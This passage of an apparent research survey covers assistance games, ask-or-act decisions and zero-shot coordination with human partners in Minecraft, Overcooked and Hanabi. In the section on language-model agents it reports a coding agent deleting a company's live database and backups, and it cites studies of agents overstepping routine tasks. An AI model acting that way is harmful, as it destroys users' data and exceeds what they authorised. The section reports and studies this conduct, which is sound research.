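$$P(s' \mid s, a^R, \theta) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R).$$

The result is a POMDP, the single-agent version of a Dec-POMDP, in which the hidden part of the state is $\theta$ and the person's actions are evidence about it. This simplification lets the agent use standard planning methods, but the agent then plans as if the person will never change their policy in response to the agent.

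### When to act and when to ask

Suppose a person wants either A or B, and the agent initially considers them equally likely. Each of the person's actions points to the goal they want 88% of the time and to the other goal otherwise. (The Boltzmann formula gives this figure when the two actions are worth 10 and 8 and the rationality coefficient $\beta$ is 1.) The agent gets a reward of 1 for acting on the right goal and −3 for acting on the wrong one. Asking the person first always gets a clear answer but reduces the reward by 0.1, so asking is worth 0.9.

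If the agent gives its favoured goal a probability of $p$, acting is worth $p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$. This is more than 0.9 only when $p$ is above 0.975.

| Actions seen, all pointing to A | Belief in A | Value of acting | Value of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.90 | Act |

The belief after two actions is $0.88^2/(0.88^2 + 0.12^2)$, or about 0.98. In the table, the agent must choose at once. If it could wait after the first action to watch one more, waiting would be worth about 0.92, so it should wait if the delay reduces that value by less than about 0.02.

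Suppose the designer sets $\beta$ to 2 when the person's true value is 1. The agent then assigns a 98% chance to the person picking the better action, so its belief reaches 0.98 after it sees one action, and it acts without asking. It is right only 88% of the time, so acting earns an average of 0.52, while asking would have earned 0.9. Habits also make the agent overconfident. If the person's second action merely repeats the first out of habit, it adds no evidence and the belief should stay at 0.88, but a model that treats slips as independent raises it to 0.98.

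The agent cannot detect either mistake from its own calculations, so the designer has to collect the cases in which the agent was 98% sure and count how often it was right.

The model can also be wrong because the person is still finding out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) tested assistants on simulated people who were learning which of several options gave the highest reward. An assistant with the correct model of their learning helped most of them. An assistant that assumed they already knew the best option, apart from random mistakes, could do worse than no assistant.

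Sometimes an agent that is unsure of a person's goal can find an action that is useful whichever goal the person has. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two ways to help someone through a puzzle with locked doors, keys and gems. One picks the action that is best on average across the possible goals, weighted by their probability. The other picks a single goal at random, according to those probabilities, and pursues it. When the quickest route to the likeliest gem would have put another gem out of reach, the averaging method kept both within reach. But it failed in the one puzzle of this kind where the assistant inferred the wrong goal, since averaging does little to help when the agent is confident and mistaken. The random method sometimes helped in that puzzle by chance.

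*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids inferring what the person wants, because even a slightly wrong model of someone's reward can lead an assistant to do harm. It builds on empowerment, which means helping people have more influence over what happens next, whatever their goals are.

### Reading an action as a message

If a robot interprets a person's actions literally, the person may be unable to correct it, as Lazarski and Fisac (2026) show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. The first possible target needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top.

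Someone who wants the first target must put their block at the side. Someone who wants the second can put it in either place, so half the time they will put it at the side too. If the robot's starting belief in the first target is $b$, a block at the side raises it to

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If $b$ is 0.3, the new belief is 0.46. The robot still favours the second target, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong structure. This happens whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong target, and the person has no move that can prevent it. A higher $\beta$ doesn't help, because the ambiguity remains even if the person never makes a mistake.

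Lazarski and Fisac's robot instead assumes that the person has thought about how a literal robot would respond. Someone who wanted the second target would then put their block on top, which is unambiguous, rather than at the side, where the robot might add another one. So if the person puts a block at the side, the robot concludes that they want the first target. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain after one action, whatever its starting belief. Both placements are equally good for the second target, so the person loses nothing by choosing the clearer one.

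This result comes from mathematics and computed examples, without tests on people. A person who wants the second target but carelessly puts a block at the side will mislead this robot. Earlier researchers raised a similar concern about robots that expect people to teach. Lazarski and Fisac answer that the person at least gains more control over what such a robot does. That seems right for someone who uses the robot often enough to learn how it interprets their actions, but less so for someone who uses it only once.

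### How AssistanceZero learns to help

For years researchers solved assistance games only in small worlds, mostly with ten or so possible goals. The Minecraft building task of Laidlaw and colleagues has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Each goal is a particular house in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, where each position can hold any of ten block types, including air. When either player changes a block, both receive a reward of 1 if the change is correct and −1 if it is incorrect.

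They first used a cloned human model as the person's fixed policy and trained an assistant with PPO. PPO could easily build a house when given the blueprint, but without it, PPO learned to do almost nothing. The players share a reward, so much of the assistant's reward depended on the simulated person's actions, which the assistant barely controlled. Even sensible guesses about where to place a block were often wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing or breaking blocks lost points, so the assistant learned to do neither.

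| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| … and rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| … and given extra training on correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues warn that changing the reward to count only the assistant's own actions might teach it to stop the person building so that it can do the work itself. They don't report that this happened. The risk arises because the assistant no longer gains anything when the person places a correct block, whereas a shared reward values the block equally whoever places it. A designer who sees only that the assistant is busier and builds a larger share of the house could mistake obstruction for help, so it is worth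 also measuring what the person managed to do.

AssistanceZero separates inferring the person's goal from choosing the assistant's actions. A neural network takes the session history as input and has four output heads. The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant might take, and the value head estimates future reward. The goal head gives the probability of each block type at every grid position in the finished house. The fourth head predicts the person's next action.

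The assistant then runs a tree search, like the chess program AlphaZero. Simulating a move requires its reward and the state that follows. In chess, the rules determine both. Here, the reward depends on a blueprint the assistant can't see, so the search estimates it using the goal head. The next state depends on what the person does, so the search estimates it using the human-action head. The value head evaluates the positions where the simulation stops. After many simulations, the search chooses a better action than the policy head did alone.

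After each batch of sessions, training adjusts each head towards a different target. The policy head learns from the search's choices, the value head from the reward the players went on to collect, and the human-action head from what the simulated person did. The goal head learns from the true blueprint, which is available in training, and an extra loss term keeps it from fitting only the houses it has seen most recently. The network therefore gets direct feedback about the house at every step, whereas PPO had to learn the connection between a person's actions and their goal from a noisy score. The assistant then plays more sessions with the updated network, which provide the next batch of training data.

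The assistant did just as well with the search switched off after training, so its advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during the game.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared this approach with imitation, testing each assistant with their piKL human model. They trained one network to predict a builder's actions without seeing the blueprint, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line, and then trained it further to copy an expert human assistant. The network built 2.3% of the house before the further training and 2.9% after it, and both versions saved the simulated person only four or five actions out of 245. The AssistanceZero assistant built 26% of the house and saved about 66 actions.

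In the user study, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human, in random order. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

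This is good evidence that an assistant trained entirely with a simulated person can help real people. But this assistant had two advantages. The first is that the houses, although new to it, came from the same collection as its training houses, which were therefore a good guide to what people were likely to build. Someone designing an assistant for a hospital ward has no collection of $\theta$s to train on. The second is that each mistake in Minecraft was just one misplaced block, which a player could easily remove.

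### When the aim changes midway

The games above keep $\theta$ fixed throughout. Real teammates change their minds or face new circumstances, as when a surgeon finds an unexpected complication. *NOPA* (2023), which concerns assistants in the home, gives the goal its own transition probability $p(g' \mid s, g, a, s')$, so the goal can change at each step like any other part of the state.

Even a small chance that the person changes goals can affect whether the agent should act or ask. Suppose that in the ask-or-act example the person has a 2% chance of switching goals at each step. After two actions that point to A, the agent's belief in A is 0.979, just enough to act. If it waits one step and sees nothing new, the belief drops to 0.96 and it should ask.

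An agent that assumes the person's aim never changes is slow to detect a change. After ten actions that point to A, it needs eleven that point to B before it favours B. An agent that allows for the 2% chance of a change needs only two, but it will also wrongly infer a new aim if the person slips twice in a row.

*ColorGrid* (2025) tested whether agents can learn this skill through reinforcement learning, without being given the formula. A leader and a follower collect blocks of three colours on a grid, and only the leader knows which colour currently earns points. That colour has about a 2% chance of changing at each step. The test had three versions, in which a right block earned 4, 2 or 1 points and a wrong one always lost 1, so the average value of a randomly picked block was positive, zero or negative.

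When random collecting earned points, the PPO follower collected everything. When it lost points, the follower collected nothing, like the PPO assistant in Minecraft. The follower learned to prefer the right colour only when random collecting neither gained nor lost points, and it still made mistakes. A simple program that went for whatever colour the leader had last collected beat the PPO follower in all three versions. Most of these comparisons used a single training run, so the exact scores are unreliable, but followers also became inactive in other versions of the experiment.

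Increasing the penalty gradually helped a lot when both players knew the colour, as it had for the tanks of Staley and colleagues. But when the follower had to infer the colour, it stopped collecting once the penalty began to rise. Scores were similar when the goal never changed, so the changing goal was not the only difficulty. Much of the trouble seems to come from using one noisy reward to teach the follower both what the leader wants and how to help.

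*Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates learning how to act from inferring what teammates want. The agents train policies in advance for many possible rewards. During the task, they estimate the current reward by comparing their teammates' behaviour with examples produced under known rewards, then use the policy that fits it, without retraining. In simulated StarCraft battles where all the teammates were programs, this raised the teammates' reward by up to 50% on the hardest maps, and it also worked when the reward changed over time. Hidden-utility self-play instead trains the agent with partners that have a variety of aims.

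*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play many rounds, with an aim that can differ each round. It gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven bound on how far the pair falls short of the best policies they could have chosen in hindsight. The bound holds only if the aims don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds. If they do, the paper proves that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist. This harder case may include people whose wishes change in response to the assistant's behaviour.

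### Whether language-model agents ask or guess

People can tell a language-model agent what they want, which removes much of the uncertainty but rarely all of it. In 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which provided software to car-rental businesses, was reportedly working on a task meant for a test copy of the system. The instruction did not enforce that limit, and the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups.

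Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who describe the case in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested how often agents overstep in this way. They wrote 69 routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository, and worded each one in 32 ways, varying how clearly they stated the action, the object and the stakes. Five combinations of model and agent software worked without asking permission for individual commands. In 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, the agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the task needed. They changed the wrong thing mainly because the request didn't make clear which object it meant, as in "the old one".

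The agents were barely less willing to act when the wording put the task on a shared or live system. But higher stakes should make a large difference in the ask-or-act example. If the penalty for a wrong act is 30 instead of 3, acting is better than asking only when the agent's belief is above 0.997, and two actions that point to A are no longer enough.

The effect of an unclear instruction also depends on which part is unclear. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the goal, context or constraints of 48 tasks either ambiguous or absent. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses, the programs that feed a model information and carry out its commands. Over 20,160 runs, unclear goals cut the share of completed tasks by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. Unclear context mainly made the agents use more computing. Unclear constraints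 cut completion by only 2 points but cut compliance with the constraints by 73, so a user who checks only that the work is finished will miss most of these violations.

Some of the fall in compliance was unavoidable, because the benchmark held agents to rules they hadn't been told. Asking questions might not have improved compliance much. Huang and colleagues didn't answer agents' questions, but estimated the effect of an answer from how the same system did with full instructions. By that estimate, answers would have helped agents finish much of their incomplete work, but they would still have broken most of the same constraints. This is probably because an agent notices a missing goal when it tries to start the task, but has no sign that a prohibition is missing. How often an agent asked depended more on the harness than on the model, so a team that changes its harness should test this again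 even if it keeps the same model.

Telling a model to ask when unsure isn't enough. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models had trouble telling complete programming instructions from incomplete ones, although interacting with the user improved their results on incomplete ones by up to 74%. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore trained a model with two rewards. The first teaches it when to ask, and depends on whether the request was ambiguous. The second teaches it what to ask by measuring how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly values a question by how far the reply shifts the model's belief towards the user's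 true goal.

Getting an agent to ask more questions is easier than getting it to ask at the right time. *CLEAT* (2026) therefore reports both how often its trained agent asked about vague instructions (about 85.6%) and how often it judged correctly whether to ask across all instructions, vague and clear (84%). Other methods with similar asking rates differed considerably in how well they judged whether to ask. Counting questions also misses agents that state an assumption and carry on, which *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) treats as distinct from both asking and not noticing the problem. Stating an assumption may be the best choice when the user can easily undo the work, but it would have done little to help PocketOS.

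Questions also take up the user's time, and users can't answer all of them. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to prefer questions that affect the task and that a typical user could answer. On incomplete programming tasks, the model matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. A simulated user answered the questions before the agent began work, so the fixed penalty of 0.1 in the ask-or-act example is still a guess for real teams. There, a question may reach a busy person, and the tenth question may be a greater burden than the first.

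## Training an agent for partners it has never met

Designers who have no good model of people often start with self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. The trained agent must then work well with a partner it never met in training, from the first encounter. Self-play prepares it poorly for this task, which is called *zero-shot coordination*.

In Coordination Ring, two cooks can work together by both going clockwise or both going anticlockwise. Copies of one agent settle on one direction early in training, and after that neither copy gains anything by trying the other direction. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with competitive games, where each player earns more by exploiting the other's habits, so self-play keeps producing new situations. In a cooperative game, self-play stops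 producing them once the copies coordinate successfully.

Researchers don't need human participants to measure how much worse agents perform with unfamiliar partners. In a test called *cross-play*, they repeat the same training from different random starting points and pair agents from different runs. Gessler and colleagues ran this test with ten agents in each of the original Overcooked kitchens.

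| Kitchen | With own copy | With an agent from another run | With an agent from another run, after varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

The agents in the last column also trained only with copies of themselves, but they began each practice game from a situation that some pairing of the ten agents had reached. This recovered most of the lost points, so Gessler and colleagues attribute the loss more to unfamiliar situations than to clashing plans.

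People can accidentally make agents fail in Cramped Room, despite the reassuring scores there. Gessler and colleagues tested agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online, including some trained with a human model. When a person left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

### What a cloned partner adds

Carroll and colleagues tested whether a rough human model makes a better training partner than a copy of the agent. They recorded pairs of people playing together and kept 12 to 17 games of about 1,200 steps for each of the five kitchens. They randomly split each kitchen's games in half and trained a clone, a model that imitates the players, on each half. One clone served as a practice partner, and the other, which the agents never met in training, stood in for a human in the test.

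There were too few games to train a network on the full state of the kitchen, so the clones received 64 hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest onion. They still got stuck, sometimes by repeatedly walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone move at random after three steps in one place.

Carroll and colleagues mainly compared three ways of training an agent with PPO. The first agent trained by self-play. The second trained in a small population whose worst members were regularly replaced with altered copies of the best. The third began in self-play and gradually switched to training with the cloned partner. Carroll and colleagues also used the clone itself as an agent, and trained a "gold standard" agent directly with the test surrogate to see how high a score was possible.

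The agents trained with other agents did very well with agents like themselves, but with the surrogate they struggled to match even the plain clone. The agent trained with the practice clone did much better with the surrogate, though it fell short of the gold standard because the practice clone and the surrogate were not the same. A planning program was more sensitive to that difference. It did well when it had the surrogate's exact policy, but got stuck in loops when it planned with the practice clone and played with the surrogate.

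Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each person played all five kitchens with one of the three types of agent. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant. In some kitchens, a person paired with this agent outscored two people playing together.

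The advantage was smaller than with the surrogate. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people learn how to get good results from a rigid agent, which a fixed clone can't do. The clones also played badly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so the agent trained with them there had learned to expect a partner unlike the people it played with.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot. It waited for soup from that pot while the person filled the bottom one. The agent trained with the clone used both pots.

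Variety alone might also explain these results, since a clone behaves more erratically than a trained agent and so exposes its partner to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because training in a population should also have added variety but didn't help. The results of Gessler and colleagues make this explanation more plausible than it looked in 2019. If it is right, training might produce the same benefit without recording anyone.

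### Training against a pool

Most methods that do without recordings have two stages:

1. Train a pool of partners $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_N$ that play in different ways, then freeze them so that they stop learning.
2. Train a new agent. For each practice game, draw a partner from the pool at random, play the game, and update only the new agent.

The new agent's training maximises its average score across the pool:

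$$\max_{\pi^A}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(\pi^A, \pi_i).$$

The partners are frozen because, if they kept learning, they would adapt to the agent and to one another until they all played alike, which is roughly what happens when a population trains together. The agent also needs a memory of the game so far, because it isn't told which partner it has and can only find out whether that partner goes clockwise by watching.

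Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, build the pool of training partners with a simple method called Fictitious Co-Play. They train 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points so that the agents develop different habits. They keep three versions of each agent: the untrained network, the version that had reached half its final score, and the finished agent. The two earlier versions stand in for weak and middling players, and they require no extra training because they are saved on the way to the finished agent.

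The agent needed those early versions to play well with new partners. With a surrogate cloned from human play, an agent trained with the full method delivered 10.6 soups a game, compared with 4.7 when the pool contained only finished agents. With an untrained partner, which acts more or less at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. An agent that has only worked with experts can apparently do little when its partner contributes nothing. Varying the partners' network designs raised the score with the human surrogate from 4.7 to 7.0 when the pool contained only finished agents, but added nothing once the early versions were included.

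In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained in different ways. They weren't told which agent was which, and after every second game they said which of their last two partners they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups on average, and people preferred it to every alternative, though its lead over the agent trained with a cloned human was only just significant ($p = 0.047$). The Fictitious Co-Play agent spent more of the game moving than the others did, which suggests that it got stuck behind people less. It also used both pots about equally, as people do.

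This result persuaded many researchers that human data was unnecessary, but the comparison was not very demanding. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, and trained the practice partner on half of them, which is about ten minutes of play per kitchen at the speed of the games in their study. The experiment shows that training with a varied pool beats training with a clone made from that little data, but it is weak evidence about how the pool would compare with a clone made from ten hours of play.

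### Partners who want something else

Every agent in such a pool tries to serve as much soup as possible, though some do it better than others. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) built a kitchen called Distant Tomato to show what this leaves out. Customers order soups of three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are far away, so onion soup is the better choice, and every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to make only onion soup.

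A person may decide to make tomato soup anyway. The Fictitious Co-Play agent had never seen anyone carry a tomato, so when the person put tomatoes in a pot, it added onions and produced a mixed soup that nobody had ordered. A partner that did nothing would have been more useful. A designer could not have predicted this from the agent's scores with its training partners.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives the practice partners hidden objectives. They define a game

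$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R_w, R_t \rangle,$$

where $\mathcal{S}$, $\mathcal{A}$ and $P$ are the states, actions and transition probabilities. One player, with policy $\pi_a$, maximises the task reward $R_t$. The other, with policy $\pi_w$, maximises a hidden reward $R_w$ that only it can see. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can raise its own reward by changing policy alone.

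There are far too many possible hidden rewards to try them all, so Yu and colleagues restrict them to weighted counts of events:

$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = \phi(s, a_1, a_2)^{\top} w.$$

The vector $\phi$ records which events have just happened, such as someone picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and $w$ gives each event a weight. A large positive weight on picking up tomatoes and a negative one on onions produces a cook who makes tomato soup. The researchers draw the weights at random, use self-play to find an approximate equilibrium for each draw, and add the partner $\pi_w$ to the pool.

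Many different weights lead to the same behaviour, so the pool fills up with duplicates. To remove them, Yu and colleagues count how often each event happens in an average game with each partner. They measure the variety of a set of partners $S$ by adding up the differences between every pair:

$$\mathrm{ED}(S) = \sum_{i,j \in S}\, \sum_k c_k\, \bigl|\mathrm{EC}^{(i)}_k - \mathrm{EC}^{(j)}_k\bigr|.$$

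Here $\mathrm{EC}^{(i)}_k$ is the average count of event $k$ with partner $i$, and $c_k$ keeps common events from outweighing rare ones. The selection starts with a random partner and repeatedly adds whichever one raises the total most. Suppose the first partner picks up 30 onions and no tomatoes in a game, candidate A picks up 29 onions and 1 tomato, and candidate B picks up 2 onions and 27 tomatoes. With equal $c_k$, A differs from the first partner by 2 and B differs by 55, so B is added next.

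Half of the 36 partners in the final pool came from this procedure. The other half pursued the ordinary task reward and got a bonus for behaving differently from one another. Without this second group, the agent did worse in Counter Circuit. The variety of partners made training unstable unless each update averaged over many games, because partners with opposite habits push the agent's policy in opposite directions.

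With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, the new agent scored 277.9 in Distant Tomato, while agents from three other pool methods scored between 15.6 and 23.3. With cloned surrogates in kitchens that had only onions, it was at best slightly ahead. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the clones covering only a narrow part of what people do.

They also tested the agents with 60 volunteers, divided among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by how helpful they were, and they clearly preferred the new agent. They then played for the highest score. In these scored games in Distant Tomato, the new agent was the only one that ever correctly added a tomato to a pot of tomatoes, which it did 1.41 times per game. With people who made onion soup, it scored 340 and the best rival scored 344, so learning about tomatoes had barely lowered its score.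 In a kitchen with three pots and several kinds of order, it scored 383 with people, while the others scored between 317 and 324. It did better there mainly because it used the middle pot.

### What the theorem covers

Yu and colleagues prove that for any policy $\pi$ that chooses actions from the current state, some hidden reward gives the game an equilibrium in which the partner plays $\pi$. They also prove that for any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a distribution of hidden rewards, with a suitable equilibrium chosen for each, such that an agent trained to respond best to the resulting partners scores within $\epsilon$ of the best possible average with real people.

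The first part is a weaker result than it sounds, because a hidden reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good for the partner. Any $\pi$ is then part of an equilibrium as long as the agent responds to it well. This is the person who "wants nothing and just acts this way" from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The theorem guarantees that a suitable distribution exists but gives no method for finding it, and putting random weights on a list of events may produce a very different one. If the list has no event for leaving a counter clear, the pool is unlikely to include a partner who cares about that.

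The theorem also covers only people who do not adapt. A policy that depends on the current state alone can't describe someone who starts on tomatoes, notices that the agent keeps fetching onions, and switches to onions. It also can't describe the players in Carroll and colleagues' study who learned the agent's route and kept out of its way. People who adapt may be easier to work with than fixed partners, but an agent trained only with fixed partners has no chance to learn how people adapt to its behaviour.

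### Generating new partners

A pool of 36 partners covers only 36 ways of playing. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes GAMMA, a method that adds more by training a network to generate new partners that resemble the existing ones and mix their ways of playing.

The network is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder $q$ reads a recorded game $\tau$ and compresses one player's style into a short list of numbers, $z$. Its decoder $p$ takes $z$ and the game so far and predicts that player's next action. Training maximises

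$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\Bigl[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\Bigr] - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\bigr).$$

The sum rewards accurate prediction. The KL term, with weight $\eta$, keeps the styles close to zero, so that a randomly drawn $z$ is likely to give a sensible player. For each practice game, the designer draws a new $z$ from a normal distribution, and the decoder uses it to play as the partner while the agent learns by PPO.

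The recordings can come from trained agents, people, or both. If the designer has a few human games, the encoder can show where people lie among the possible styles. Liang and colleagues train the network further on the human games, then take the average $\bar z$ of their encodings and draw practice partners from $\mathcal{N}(\bar z, I)$. The designer then needs only enough human data to choose which synthetic partners the agent should practise with most, rather than enough to build a complete partner.

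Liang and colleagues tested agents from nine methods with 80 people, in one-minute games in two kitchens. The kitchens were Counter Circuit and a harder version of it, where players can make onion or tomato soup and one wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. In the harder kitchen, the best agent trained directly with a simulated pool scored 64, and adding GAMMA to the same pool raised this to 88. The version of GAMMA aimed at human styles did best in both kitchens, beating the strongest method without GAMMA by 60% in Counter Circuit and by 43% in the harder kitchen.

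In the harder kitchen, that strongest method was Carroll and colleagues' older one, training with a plain clone. It beat all three simulated pools, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues had found. This time the clone was trained on more recordings, as Liang and colleagues assumed a dataset of 20 to 50 games, and the kitchen allowed more strategies that a simulated pool could miss.

One of the pools had no partners who made tomato soup. The method used to build it selects partners whose strategies clash, but avoids clashes that make a game unrecoverable, as mixing onion cooks with tomato cooks can. The network trained on that pool never produced a tomato cook either, and its agent did poorly with people. Liang and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out". GAMMA can blend the styles in its recordings, but it can't be relied on to produce a cook who uses an ingredient that nobody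 in the recordings used.

### Partners who avoid a place

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, get variety by making some situations unpleasant for the practice partners. They choose a set $B$ of blocked states and subtract a penalty $\alpha$ from the ordinary reward $r$ whenever play enters one of them:

$$r' = \begin{cases} r - \alpha & \text{if the new state is in } B, \\ r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

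In practice, the method uses a smoother penalty that grows as play gets closer to a blocked state. A cook penalized near one corner of the ring has to go around the other way, but still makes soup. This partner is slightly inefficient in a consistent way, as many people are.

One network plays all these partners by taking the blocked states as an input, so there is no large population to train and store. The main agent trains alongside it with the ordinary reward. Half of its practice is with copies of itself and half is with a partner that avoids certain states, but the main agent isn't told which.

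Blocking the wrong state makes a useless partner. If the cook avoids the place where it picks up plates, it can't serve anything. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate how much each blocked state $\tilde s$ lowers the expected score, a loss they call $\Delta V(\tilde s)$, and choose states with probability

$$P(\tilde{s}) \propto \exp(-\kappa\, \Delta V(\tilde{s})).$$

$\kappa$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first, all states are equally likely to be chosen. By the end, a state whose loss is 3 points higher than another's is chosen about a twentieth as often.

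The largest gain came in a game where four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different one of four goals, which they can divide up in 24 ways. Agents trained with ordinary self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves but 77 in cross-play. Fictitious Co-Play scored 236 in cross-play, and state blocking scored 957. In Overcooked, state blocking also had the best cross-play scores in the four harder kitchens, including 316 in Coordination Ring, where the next best method scored 175.

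Forty people then played one-minute games in the five kitchens without knowing which method had produced their partner, and the order was balanced across participants. The state-blocking agent had the highest score in every kitchen, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for smooth coordination. Kang and colleagues tuned their method separately for each environment but ran the other methods with their published settings, which probably explains some of the lead.

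Cross-play scores in this paper also differ from another study's results with real people. E3T, a self-play method that makes the partner act partly at random and teaches the agent to predict the partner's actions, scored 38 in cross-play in Counter Circuit, well below Fictitious Co-Play's 107. In the study by Jha and colleagues, E3T was better than Fictitious Co-Play with real people. Differences in how each group ran the methods may explain some of this, but a designer shouldn't choose between methods on cross-play scores alone.

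### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

Jha and colleagues varied the kitchen rather than the partner. Their agent trains purely by self-play, but every game takes place in a new kitchen from a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ solvable layouts. Carroll and colleagues had proposed this kind of experiment in 2019 because an agent facing arbitrary kitchens might have to learn more general ways of cooperating.

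In a small test game, two players had to reach different goal squares. Agents trained by self-play on one fixed grid often headed for the same square as a stranger. A habit such as "always go to the upper square" works only while the squares stay in the same place. Agents trained with randomly placed goals had never seen that grid, but they scored 0.931 on it with strangers, compared with 0.955 for a perfect responder.

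Jha and colleagues kept the five standard Overcooked kitchens out of training and also tested every method in 100 newly generated kitchens. The Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents, each trained in a single kitchen, scored zero in the new ones. They had learned sequences of moves that worked in one kitchen, so their ability to cope with different partners didn't help when the layout changed.

Eighty people tested the agents, half in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. The agent trained across kitchens scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, which had trained in the test kitchens. People still rated the cross-kitchen agent as more adaptable, less frustrating and more enjoyable than the others, and it collided with them least. Jha and colleagues suggest that it learned to give way, which is useful almost everywhere. But an agent that gives way to someone with a poor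 plan will serve less soup.

Further training in one kitchen improved the agent's cross-play there but worsened it in unfamiliar kitchens. That trade-off is acceptable when the designer knows exactly where the agent will work, but probably not for a household robot, whose owners may rearrange the furniture.

### Games that need a shared convention

All of these methods face a harder test when players know different things. In some OvercookedV2 kitchens, no fixed policy works with strangers, so the two cooks have to agree on a signal during the game. For one of these kitchens, Chirra and colleagues compare published scores with those of their own coding agents. Self-play agents scored 145 with their own copies and −81 with agents from other runs. Starting practice games from varied situations, which had helped a lot in the old kitchens, raised the score with agents from other runs only to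 −55. Fictitious Co-Play scored 6 with agents from other runs, but it had barely learned the task and scored only 35 with its own copies.

A program written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 172 when paired with programs from separate runs. The model had two hours to write and test it and could not see the programs from other runs, though it wrote some alternative partners to test its drafts with. Its instructions were to do well with partners made by someone else. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, the more capable models produced programs that scored higher with copies of themselves but had a larger gap between that score and their score with unfamiliar partners.

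Programs that models write separately may work together partly because the models share a lot of background knowledge. People share much of that knowledge too, so it could also help the programs work with human partners.

The card game Hanabi gives some idea of how the programs might do with people. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. Experienced players agree on conventions about what a hint implies, and a newcomer can't derive them from the rules. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built surrogates for human players from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online community. They first trained the surrogates to imitate the players, then improved them by self-play with a penalty for straying from human play. piKL uses a similar penalty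 with search.

They keep the surrogates on their server so that nobody can train against them. Entrants register an experiment in advance and get 1,000 games. They may also use 3,079 of the human games, a number kept small to favor methods that need little data.

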